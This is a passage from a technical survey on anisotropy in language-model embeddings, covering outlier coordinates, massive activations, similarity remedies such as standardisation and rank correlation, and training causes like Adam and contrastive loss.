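For an ordinary coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1, the product of its values in two independent vectors has variance 1. For a coordinate with mean 10 and the same variance, the product has variance 201, so that coordinate adds as much variance to the dot product as 201 ordinary ones. In Euclidean distance the mean cancels, and the coordinate contributes the same as an ordinary one.

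This probably explains an odd result for BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the deletion test with Euclidean distance, choosing coordinates by their variance. Deleting the top coordinate in layer 12 gave an r² of 0.990, compared with 0.213 in the cosine test. (Their distance figures for RoBERTa and XLNet are identical to the cosine figures, probably because of a copying error.) A rogue dimension can therefore badly distort cosine similarity while barely affecting Euclidean distance, and in that case centring should be enough to correct the cosine.

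Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements after deleting five coordinates. The average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in all layers, including the last layer of GPT-2, which had seemed almost maximally context-specific. They conclude that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates and is not a property of the whole space. Their evidence is strong for the average cosine in these four models, but it doesn't show how evenly the remaining coordinates vary.

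### What these coordinates do inside the model

A coordinate's dominance of cosine similarity might be justified if the model also relied on that coordinate more than any other. To check this, Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured how much this changed the model's predicted probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over 10,000 predictions. Zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the cosine similarity would suggest. The change was close to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, while BERT showed a smaller mismatch between a dimension's effect on predictions and its share of the similarity.

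Much of the variation in these coordinates reflects position and punctuation. In each model, the coordinate with the highest variance takes distinctive values for full stops, for the first token of the input, or for both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of different inputs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words are. For tokens at other positions, the average is 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

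Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied layer normalisation, which standardises a vector's mean and variance at the end of each BERT layer, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. In BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381 have extreme scales and biases in at least half of the layers. Zeroing these scales and biases in all twelve layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 when random pairs of coordinates were zeroed. It also lowered a fine-tuned model's score on the sentence similarity benchmark STS-B by 44 points. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, replicated this over five fine-tuning runs, with the STS-B score falling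 from 89.0 to 35.7.

The two findings are compatible because the interventions differ. Kovaleva and colleagues changed every layer, so each layer received a distorted input from the one below. The model still worked when they zeroed the coordinates in the last layer alone, but performance fell further as they included earlier layers. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer near the output. The damage seems to come from later layers that depend on the coordinate. Deleting a coordinate from stored embeddings cannot cause this kind of damage because no later layers run. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that a model could recover if they zeroed both coordinates before fine-tuning, with a loss of only 1.6 points on STS-B.

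The two main explanations for these coordinates are token position and word frequency. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, favour position. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned vector to each input token to mark its place in the sequence, and these position vectors have extreme values in the same coordinates as the later layers. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 holds the largest value of every contextual embedding they examined. Luo and colleagues then trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. A single coordinate held the maximum of 83% of all embeddings in the model with position vectors, and no such coordinate appeared in the other model.

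That experiment has a serious confound. The model without position vectors may have had no outliers because it had learned so little. It could not tell word order, and its perplexity (the exponential of its loss, so lower is better) was 354, against 4.3 for the normal model. Kovaleva and colleagues saw outliers emerge during training at about the time the loss began to fall.

Luo and colleagues also set the outlier coordinates to zero in finished embeddings, which is closer to what a user of embeddings would do. The average cosine fell close to zero. For mean-pooled sentence embeddings from the best layer, the Spearman correlation with human ratings on STS-B rose from 0.586 to 0.631 in BERT and from 0.566 to 0.606 in RoBERTa. It also rose on six other similarity sets, though very little on some. The scores of linear classifiers trained on the embeddings changed by at most half a percentage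 point. Averaged GloVe vectors still scored higher than either model on the STS sets from 2012 to 2015, so the outliers account for only part of the weakness of these embeddings.

Two studies link outlier values to word frequency but disagree on the direction of the effect. Puccetti and colleagues found that the size of the outlier values in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how often the input token occurs in the training data. When they disabled the outliers in all layers, BERT predicted frequent tokens more often. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found the reverse in larger, newer models that predict the next token.

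Macocco and colleagues call a coordinate an outlier if its value is among the most extreme 1% in its layer for at least half of the inputs. Using 50,000 Wikipedia passages, they found between 4 and 38 outliers among the several thousand coordinates in the last layer of each of eight models. Zeroing the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B lowered its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing 36 random coordinates changed almost nothing. When they kept only the outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

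A token's score is a dot product with its row of the unembedding matrix, so it also splits into one term per coordinate. For tokens such as "the", the 36 outlier coordinates in Pythia-12B add about as much to the score as the other 5,084 together. They add this amount even in contexts where the model correctly predicts "States", so the other coordinates have to outweigh it there. Frequent tokens therefore have an advantage in every context, which makes them hubs if we treat prediction as a search for the best-matching vocabulary item.

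Five of the eight models fit this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the outliers hardly affects accuracy. In StableLM-12B, it reduces accuracy from 49.4% to 30.2%, but the remaining predictions become less varied rather than more. Macocco and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Puccetti and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of model and defined outliers differently. Where the outliers are zeroed could also matter, since zeroing a coordinate in every layer also disrupts later computation.

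When comparing embeddings, a coordinate's exact function in the model matters less than whether its value varies with the input. An almost constant push towards predicting "the" can be essential for prediction, but it doesn't help distinguish one context from another, so removing it from a similarity score should discard little useful information.

### Extreme values on single tokens

Some very large values occur only at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a *massive activation* as a single value, at one token and one coordinate, that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. For a short sentence, a layer of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 values, of which at most four are massive. They lie in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The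 largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2.

These values are nearly constant, and the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94%. Sun and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are large for many tokens, and none of these had massive activations.

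A massive activation in a single token can distort a mean-pooled embedding. If the first token has a value of 2,600 in some coordinate, it adds 130 to the average over 20 tokens and 13 to the average over 200 tokens, when typical values are well below 1. Embeddings pooled from a middle layer would then share a large offset whose size depends mainly on the length of the text. Leaving the first token out of the average removes its contribution, although a delimiter later in the text can have the same effect. Massive activations shrink in the last few layers, so embeddings taken from there are less affected.

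Massive activations may also distort the deletion test. Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models that have them on the first token only. With inputs of 128 tokens, about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. Those few pairs could produce most of the variance in Euclidean distance, and a Pearson correlation is very sensitive to such extremes. In GPT-2's layer 8, deleting the highest-variance coordinate leaves r² for distance at 0.990, but deleting three lowers it to 0.007. We would expect this pattern if several coordinates became huge at the same tokens. The 0.007 may therefore be a poor measure of how deletion affects ordinary pairs. Repeating the test without first tokens, or with a rank correlation between the old and new scores, would check this.

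### Standardisation and rank correlation

The two simplest remedies need no training. Standardisation replaces each value x in a coordinate by

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over a reference set. Every coordinate then has mean 0 and variance 1, so none can dominate through its offset or its spread. Queries and documents need the same μ and σ. Coordinates that hardly vary deserve a check, since dividing by a tiny σ magnifies whatever noise they contain.

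Rank correlation can be computed from two embeddings alone, without a reference set. It is the Spearman correlation again, this time between the coordinates of the two embeddings, so only the order of the values within each vector matters. A value of 180 counts only as the largest in its vector. With 768 coordinates, one that ranks first in both vectors adds only 0.004 to the correlation.

If a system stores the ranks after subtracting their mean and scaling them to length one, the cosine between two stored vectors equals the rank correlation of the original vectors, so an ordinary vector index can still do the search. But ranking doesn't remove an offset spread over hundreds of coordinates. If the same coordinates tend to be high in every vector, unrelated vectors will have similar ranks.

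Timkey and van Schijndel tested both remedies against human ratings of 4,577 word pairs from four lists, including WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. They averaged each word's contextual embeddings over 200 to 500 sentences because the ratings are for words out of context. They compared the original vectors with four alternatives: standardised vectors, centred vectors, ranks, and all-but-the-top, which centres the vectors and removes the leading principal components (here, seven).

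Standardisation was the most reliable method, improving agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Rank correlation improved agreement in all layers of all models, but often by less. Centring alone also helped considerably, except in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance as well as large means. All-but-the-top generally worked, but agreement stayed poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component worked better for RoBERTa, but no number of components helped much in GPT-2's last layer.

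With the corrections, later layers matched human ratings about as well as middle layers or better. Earlier studies had found that the last layers matched these ratings poorly and concluded that they had become specialised for predicting words. At least for word meaning, the last layers still contained the information, but uncorrected cosine similarity did not reflect it. The test averages hundreds of occurrences of each word, which removes much of the variation due to context, so it is weaker evidence about single occurrences or whole sentences.

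### When rank correlation beats cosine

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, June 2026) compared nineteen similarity measures on sentence embeddings from a much wider range of models. Ten of the nineteen encoders, such as E5 and BGE, were trained to produce embeddings, and the other nine were plain language models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The labels came from seven datasets of sentence pairs: three with graded similarity, two for paraphrase, and two for inference, where only entailment counted as similar.

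Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. Nine of the 19 encoders were crowded. On these, replacing cosine with rank correlation raised the Spearman correlation with the labels by an average of 0.053. Summing absolute differences, which gives large coordinates less weight than summing squared differences, raised it by 0.028, and variants of that sum raised it by up to 0.051. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine. On the other ten encoders, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 on average.

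| Encoder | Share of variance in top coordinate | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.572 |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.4% | 0.954 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 2.6% | 0.406 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.5% | 0.445 |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.696 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.3% | 0.016 |

Random pairs of E5-large embeddings have a higher average cosine than those of Qwen2.5-7B, but no coordinate dominates in E5-large, and replacing cosine with another measure brings no benefit. A high average cosine is therefore a poor reason to abandon cosine for ranking. Across all nineteen encoders, the gain from the best alternative measure had a linear correlation of 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of variance (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case) and 0.69 with the average cosine.

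Training could also explain why the alternatives help some encoders and not others, because most of the crowded encoders are plain language models. Parupudi points to two exceptions. E5-Mistral was trained to produce embeddings but is crowded, and the alternatives help it. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model with no dominant coordinate, and the alternatives don't help it. These are only two encoders, but the correlation also holds among the nine crowded ones alone.

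Parupudi also removed the top ten principal components from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, this raised cosine's average score from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, whereas removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. This is good evidence that a few high-variance directions cause the problem, but it cannot show that single coordinates do, because a principal component may combine many coordinates.

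The gain helps someone who must use a plain language model, but switching to a better encoder helps far more. Cosine averaged 0.602 on the ten well-spread encoders, well above anything the alternatives achieved on the crowded ones. Parupudi compared the measures on unchanged vectors and did not test standardisation, so the study doesn't show whether changing the measure or standardising the vectors works better for sentences.

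### Dominant directions that lie across the axes

The per-coordinate test depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a set of vectors preserves their cosines and distances but changes their coordinates, and so how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine. A rotation can spread an offset in one coordinate thinly over all of them.

Variance can also be concentrated in one direction even when it is spread evenly across the coordinates. Suppose 768 coordinates contain independent noise with variance 1, and each vector also has added to it a random multiple, with variance 1, of a fixed pattern that is +1 in half of the coordinates and −1 in the other half. Each coordinate now has variance 2, an equal share of the total. Yet the variance along the pattern is 769 out of a total of 1,536, so a single direction accounts for half of it. The decomposition by coordinate doesn't reveal this direction.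 Standardisation divides every coordinate by the same number, which leaves all the cosines unchanged. Ranking doesn't help much either, because no individual value is extreme.

Layer normalisation acts on each coordinate of a transformer's internal vectors separately, so the choice of axes matters, which is probably why rogue dimensions appear there. There is less reason to expect them in finished embeddings that have passed through a further linear map, like the two at the end of EmbeddingGemma, because such a map can spread one dominant internal coordinate over the whole output.

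A quick check is to compare the top coordinate's share of the variance with the first principal component's share. If the two are about equal, the dominant direction lies close to an axis, and standardisation can deal with it. If the component's share is much larger, the direction runs across many coordinates and needs a method that can find directions off the axes, such as removing principal components. Mistral-7B appears to be a mild case of the second kind. In Parupudi's data, its top coordinate has 3.2% of the variance, but its effective dimension is only about 16 out of 4,096. The first component's share is always at least one divided by the effective dimension, so it must be roughly 6% or more.

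## Where anisotropy comes from and what changing the training does

A few rogue dimensions can produce most of a high average cosine, but that doesn't explain why training gives the vectors a shared offset. Researchers have attributed the offset to the uneven frequency of words, the optimiser, or the attention mechanism. Some of these explanations apply to the static vectors in the unembedding matrix and others to contextual embeddings, so more than one can be right.

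### How the softmax loss pushes rare tokens away

A language model scores each possible next token i by the dot product of its final hidden vector h with row eᵢ of the unembedding matrix, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities pᵢ. If t is the token that actually comes next, the training loss is −ln p_t, or

L = −e_t · h + ln Σⱼ exp(eⱼ · h)

The gradient of this loss, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, rederive from earlier work, determines how each row moves in a training step. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the changes are

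correct token t: +η(1 − p_t) h

any other token i: −η pᵢ h

Each training step moves the correct token's row towards the hidden vector h and all the other rows away from it. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its steps lead away from a hidden vector. These steps would largely cancel if hidden vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but if the vectors share an offset, the rare tokens drift together in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues (2019) called the resulting crowding "representation degeneration", and Biś and colleagues (2021) called the shared push the "common enemy effect".

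The push should be strongest early in training, because an untrained model gives every token about the same probability, which is far too high for rare tokens. Once the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, the many small pushes on a token and the occasional large pull balance on average.

Gao and colleagues proposed adding a penalty to the loss, the *cosine regulariser*. In the form that Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, give, it is

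R = (λ / V²) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The double sum covers every pair of tokens, but the identity for the average cosine reduces it to

R = λ(|u|² − 1/V)

where u is the mean of the rows after scaling each to length one. The regulariser therefore penalises the shared offset and nothing else.

Ding and colleagues added the regulariser while fine-tuning M-BART, a pretrained multilingual model, to translate from English to Romanian. An isotropy score that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.88 both with and without it. Translation quality hardly changed either, at 26.15 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) without the regulariser and 26.07 with it. Because the regulariser barely affected the geometry, this experiment can't show whether a smaller offset would help.

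### Why Adam shifts the whole table

The steps of all the rows sum to zero because the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, their rows move by +0.3ηh, −0.2ηh and −0.1ηh. Under plain gradient descent, the mean row therefore never moves. The common enemy effect separates rare tokens from frequent ones, but it can't by itself move the whole table away from the origin. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that the optimiser does this.

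Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. For every number in the table, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient, called the *second moment*, and divides each step by its square root. A rare token's row receives a large gradient only when that token is the correct one, so its second moment is small. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment is roughly proportional to the token's frequency (linear fits had an average R² of 0.85). A token 100 times rarer therefore moves about 10 times as far for the same gradient. If the third token in the example is 100 times rarer than the other two, its step grows from −0.1 to −1.0 relative to theirs, and the sum becomes −0.9ηh instead of zero.

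The proposed remedy, *Coupled Adam*, replaces each token's second moment with the average over the vocabulary. All rows of the embedding matrix then have the same effective learning rate, and their steps sum to zero again. The rest of the network still uses ordinary Adam.

They trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The smaller models follow the GPT-2 design and have up to 760 million parameters, and their figures are averages over three runs. The larger models have a newer design and 1.3 or 2.6 billion parameters, and their figures come from one run each. In the table, relative offset is the length of the mean row divided by the average row length. Word similarity is the average Pearson correlation between the cosines of rows and human ratings on four lists of word pairs.

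| Model and training data | Optimiser | Relative offset | Word similarity | Test loss | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.73 | 0.03 | 2.68 | 38.5% |
| 760M, 20B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.01 | 0.58 | 2.65 | 39.2% |
| 2.6B, 52B tokens | Adam | 0.40 | 0.55 | 2.257 | 45.1% |
| 2.6B, 52B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.06 | 0.66 | 2.273 | 44.1% |
| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.41 | 0.54 | 2.131 | 49.0% |
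| 2.6B, 210B tokens | Coupled Adam | 0.14 | 0.67 | 2.129 | 49.2% |

The change in geometry is large and consistent. In the 760M model trained with Adam, row length and token frequency had a correlation of −0.64, as we would expect if rare tokens had moved farthest. With Coupled Adam, the correlation was +0.81. Training the embeddings of a 125M model using gradient descent with momentum also kept the mean near the origin, but the loss was slightly higher than with Coupled Adam.

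The benefit to the language model itself is much less certain. Coupled Adam lowered the loss in eight of the nine small settings. In the large models, it did worse when the amount of data was close to compute-optimal (the amount that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget). With four times as much data, it lowered the 2.6B model's loss by 0.002, which is too small to rely on with one run per optimiser.

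The gain in word similarity was measured with raw cosines, and Biś and colleagues had found that subtracting the mean makes such embedding tables almost perfectly isotropic. Centring the finished table might therefore produce much of the same gain without retraining.

Coupled Adam did not remove the offset completely in the largest runs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the cause is *weight tying*, which means using one table for both input and output vectors. The cancellation holds only for gradients from the output side, and a tied table also receives gradients from the input side.

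### Self-attention and weight tying

The softmax and the optimiser act directly on static vectors. They explain less well why contextual embeddings crowd together in the middle layers of a network, or why this would happen in a model without a large vocabulary of rare tokens. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for such cases by measuring the average cosine in four families of language models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, and in transformers for speech and images.

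All the character and byte models had a substantial average cosine in at least one layer, and those that take characters or bytes as input and also predict them tended to have the highest values. In the speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. These results are hard to explain by rare words alone, although characters and bytes also differ a good deal in frequency. Results varied more among the image models. ViT had low values throughout, and MiT, also a transformer, was close to isotropic. Most convolutional networks, which don't use self-attention, also had low values, with ResNet-50 as the exception.

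Godey and colleagues also asked whether a common drift accounts for the high cosines. They compared the average cosine with the length of the mean vector across layers and found no significant correlation in some models, including HuBERT and a version of Whisper. A common drift could still be present in those models, because the length of the mean vector also depends on how long each layer's vectors are.

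Godey and colleagues propose a mechanism that involves *self-attention*, in which each position in a text takes in information from other positions. Every position has a query vector q and a key vector k. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key gives a score, and a softmax over all j turns the scores into weights. When one weight is very large, position i takes nearly all its information from a single position. They call this *sharp* attention.

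In one experiment, random input sequences were fed to an untrained BERT block, with the same vector added to every input. Attention became sharper as this offset got longer. At every offset length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs, possibly because an untrained block attends to all positions almost equally and so adds nearly the same average to each.

Godey and colleagues examined checkpoints of one BERT model to see whether this happens during training. The mean query and mean key gradually aligned, pointing in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones. Attention became sharper over the same period. They conclude that the drift makes dot products larger, which helps the model form sharp attention patterns.

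The algebra supports only part of this. If q̄ and k̄ are the mean query and mean key, and q̃ᵢ and k̃ⱼ are the deviations from them, the score splits into four terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + q̃ᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · k̃ⱼ + q̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, and adding a constant to all scores does not change a softmax. Alignment between the mean query and the mean key therefore raises the scores without sharpening attention. The mean query can sharpen attention through the third term, which directs all positions to the same keys. But BERT adds a learned constant when it computes queries, so it could produce a large mean query even if its embeddings had no offset.

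*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributes this to the absence of weight tying, according to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's summary. Pythia models use self-attention, so self-attention alone cannot be enough to cause strong anisotropy. Weight tying is a plausible contributor because the input and output share one embedding table, so any offset from the output side also enters the first layer. However, comparing finished model families cannot separate the effect of weight tying from the effects of other differences in training.

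In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small transformers and found low average cosines between final-layer vectors. Together with MiT, these models suggest that attention can make an offset more likely but does not make one inevitable.

### Frequent tokens and dominant directions

Besides an offset, anisotropy can take the form of variance concentrated in a few directions. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) try to explain this second kind in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They assume that embeddings with related meanings lie near a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Close to any point, such a surface is almost flat. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point 0.1 along the curve from where a tangent line touches it is about 0.005 away from that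 line. In general, a small displacement of size t along the surface has a *tangent* part of about t and a *normal* part, at right angles to the surface, of order t².

This difference also affects training. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and its error signals. Inputs that vary mostly in tangent directions therefore produce updates mostly in those directions, and the normal updates are smaller by a factor of order t. The layer then responds more strongly to the tangent directions, later error signals depend on them more, and the next updates strengthen this response further. Bernas and colleagues expect this effect to be strongest for frequent tokens, because they assume these tokens stay closest to their centres.

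Bernas and colleagues tested this assumption by following each token's input vector through the later saved versions of a model. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance. The correlation was only −0.2 in EuroBERT-210m, and in EuroBERT-610m it was about +0.1, the opposite of the expected direction. They treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect and suggest that its balanced multilingual data is responsible. However, these distances measure movement during training, so Adam's larger relative steps for rare tokens could produce the same pattern.

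Their main experiment covered ten models. They used the leading principal components of activations from the first 30% of training as a stand-in for the tangent directions, and compared the gradient in these directions with the gradient in an equal number of other directions. Early in training, the gradient in the principal-component directions was often at least ten times as large. The ratio usually fell later; in the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, for example, it fell from 20.6 to 1.6.

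This is good evidence that uneven activations and uneven updates occur together, but weak evidence for the curved surface. The gradient is computed from activations, so directions in which activations vary widely will tend to have large gradients whatever shape the cloud of activations has. Bernas and colleagues offer an explanation for anisotropy but no remedy, and nobody has yet tested the explanation by changing the curvature or the token frequencies and retraining.

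### How contrastive training spreads vectors

Models made specifically for embeddings usually go through *contrastive training*, which teaches them to place matching texts close together and other texts farther apart. For a text with unit vector x and a matching text with vector x⁺, a common form of the loss is

L = −cos(x, x⁺)/τ + ln Σⱼ exp(cos(x, yⱼ)/τ)

The sum covers the matching text and the other texts in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much the nearest texts dominate the sum. The first term rewards a high cosine with the match, and the second rewards low cosines with the other texts.

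Wang and Isola (2020) gave these two effects the names *alignment* and *uniformity*, with a measure for each:

alignment = average of |x − x⁺|² over matching pairs

uniformity = ln of the average of exp(−2|x − y|²) over random pairs

Lower values are better for both. Uniformity is 0 if all the vectors are identical and about −4 for perfectly even noise in 768 dimensions, where random pairs have a squared distance of about 2. The earlier noise with an offset would score −0.8, and the two-cluster cloud about −2.7, so uniformity responds to both offsets and clusters.

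SimCSE, a widely used contrastive method from 2021, can make matching pairs without labels. It passes each sentence through the model twice, and dropout, which randomly switches off some internal values during training, makes the two vectors slightly different. These two vectors form the matching pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives. A supervised version uses pairs in which one sentence entails the other, with contradictions as extra negatives.

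Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share of the sum in the loss. At a temperature of 0.05, a negative with a cosine of 0.9 is pushed about 3,000 times as hard as one with a cosine of 0.5, because exp(0.4/0.05) is about 2,981. Training therefore mainly pushes apart the sentences that the model most easily confuses.

The loss does not penalise an offset directly. Suppose, as in the earlier offset example, that every cosine equals b + (1 − b)c, where b is the baseline and c is the cosine of the remaining variation. In the loss, the added b cancels, which leaves the same formula with the temperature τ replaced by τ/(1 − b). A baseline of 0.8 therefore turns a temperature of 0.05 into 0.25. Reducing the offset allows larger gaps in cosine between matches and other texts, but a model can also lower its loss by raising c for matches relative to other texts while the offset stays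 the same.

This may help to explain a result in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which studied word vectors from Llama models after several kinds of further training. The first stage let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which raised the average cosine in every layer of the 1.3B model. The paper's conclusion mistakenly states the opposite. Adding unsupervised contrastive training lowered the average cosine, while adding supervised contrastive training produced the highest values.

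Yet the models with supervised contrastive training generally did best when Feng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' word vectors. One task was to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. After either kind of contrastive training, the cosine between the word's two occurrences became the most consistent input for the classifier. A classifier can learn its threshold, so a high baseline cosine does little harm. The contrastive loss also acts on whole sentences and constrains individual word vectors only indirectly.

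Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*, found that contrastive training on text alone can also change the embeddings of images, audio and video. They took Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts all four kinds of input, fine-tuned only its language component on pairs of sentences, and then put that component back into the full model. The average cosine similarity fell for all four kinds of input.

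Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned a shared representation of the different media. The fall in average cosine does not prove this, because all the inputs pass through the same language component. If that component adds a common offset, reducing the offset for text could also reduce it for images without relating any image to its caption.

Their second measurement is more convincing. They found each image's nearest neighbours among other images and its caption's nearest neighbours among other captions, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. This overlap increased after text-only training in both sizes of a related vision model. Shared neighbours require the items to be related similarly in both media, which a common offset alone would not produce.

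### Whether a more even spread makes a better model

Researchers often assumed that anisotropy wastes a model's capacity. If so, forcing the vectors to spread out should improve performance. Ding and colleagues tested this in fine-tuning with three methods: the cosine regulariser; *spectrum control*, which pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly declining curve; and a *flow model*, which learns an invertible map from the embeddings to an isotropic Gaussian.

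A comparison on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, tested three models with and without these methods, using three runs per setting. Only two of about 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. Spectrum control sometimes stopped the models from learning, so that they gave the same answer for every input.

In translation, spectrum control raised M-BART's isotropy score from about 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered its BLEU score from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. The flow model left quality about the same on a smaller dataset and took roughly ten times as long to train. Ding and colleagues advise against using these methods to improve performance. Their results are strong evidence against forcing an even spectrum on a pretrained model, but are less informative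 about training that avoids an offset from the start, as Coupled Adam does.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) tried regularising towards both more and less anisotropy, using a variant of IsoScore, which ignores the mean. According to Bernas and colleagues' summary of that work, keeping or increasing anisotropy improved performance in many settings. This doesn't conflict with the Coupled Adam results, because a model can lose its shared offset and still have most of its variance in a few useful directions.

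Kulkarni and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether geometry predicts performance. Their 108 models share one basic design and have 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They varied the amount of data, batch size, learning rate and *weight decay*, which pulls weights towards zero during training. For each model, they used the singular values of the unembedding matrix to compute its effective rank as a percentage of the maximum.

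Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28M models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80%. Among the 4M models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from about 10% to 80%.

The training settings explain much of this variation. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak decay. Ending training at 10% of the peak learning rate, instead of lowering the rate almost to zero, kept the rank higher but worsened the loss. Comparing two models trained with different settings can therefore show almost any relation between evenness and quality.

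Kulkarni and colleagues found that more data raised both rank and performance. However, they kept the number of training steps constant, so models with more data also had larger batches, and the effects of data and batch size can't be separated. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained for more steps when they added data, and found that the relative offset grew under ordinary Adam, from 0.67 to 0.82 in their 125M model. The number of optimiser steps may therefore affect the geometry more than the amount of text does, but the two studies used different scores, so this needs a direct test.

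Kulkarni and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that low effective rank causes small models to get worse late in training. Pythia-14M does get worse, and its effective rank drops sharply at the same time. They trained a closely matched model with a different arrangement of attention, and neither change occurred. Another version, trained with less data and smaller batches, had a much lower rank but no rise in loss, so low rank is not sufficient to cause the decline.

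Low effective rank did matter when compression reduced the precision of the models' weights. Some 4M models trained with little weight decay had a good loss but a very low effective rank, and they performed much worse after compression. This is a reason to check a small model's geometry before compressing it, even if its loss is good.

A learning-rate experiment by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk shows that a geometric score can change greatly with little change in performance. They varied the effective learning rate of the embeddings in a 125M-parameter model trained with Coupled Adam. The partition-function ratio fell from 0.97 at the lowest rate to 0.01 at the highest, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99, and the correlation with human word ratings stayed between 0.55 and 0.58. The mean row was never longer than 6% of the average row length, so a large relative offset did not cause the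 low ratios. The cause was probably longer rows, whose average length reached about 22 at the highest rate.

The language-model loss may be the wrong test for embeddings used in search. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) altered queries with spelling mistakes, synonyms and other changes. They measured the fall in each retrieval model's nDCG@10, a score for how well it ranks relevant documents in its first ten results, and compared this fall with the average cosine of the model's document embeddings.

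Retrieval models with a higher average cosine were more fragile. Average cosine had a correlation above 0.9 with the damage from spelling mistakes on two of the three datasets, and 0.75 on the third. For synonyms, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.97. IsoScore had no consistent relation to the damage. There were only seven models, and they also differed in design and training data, so the offset may not be the cause of the fragility.

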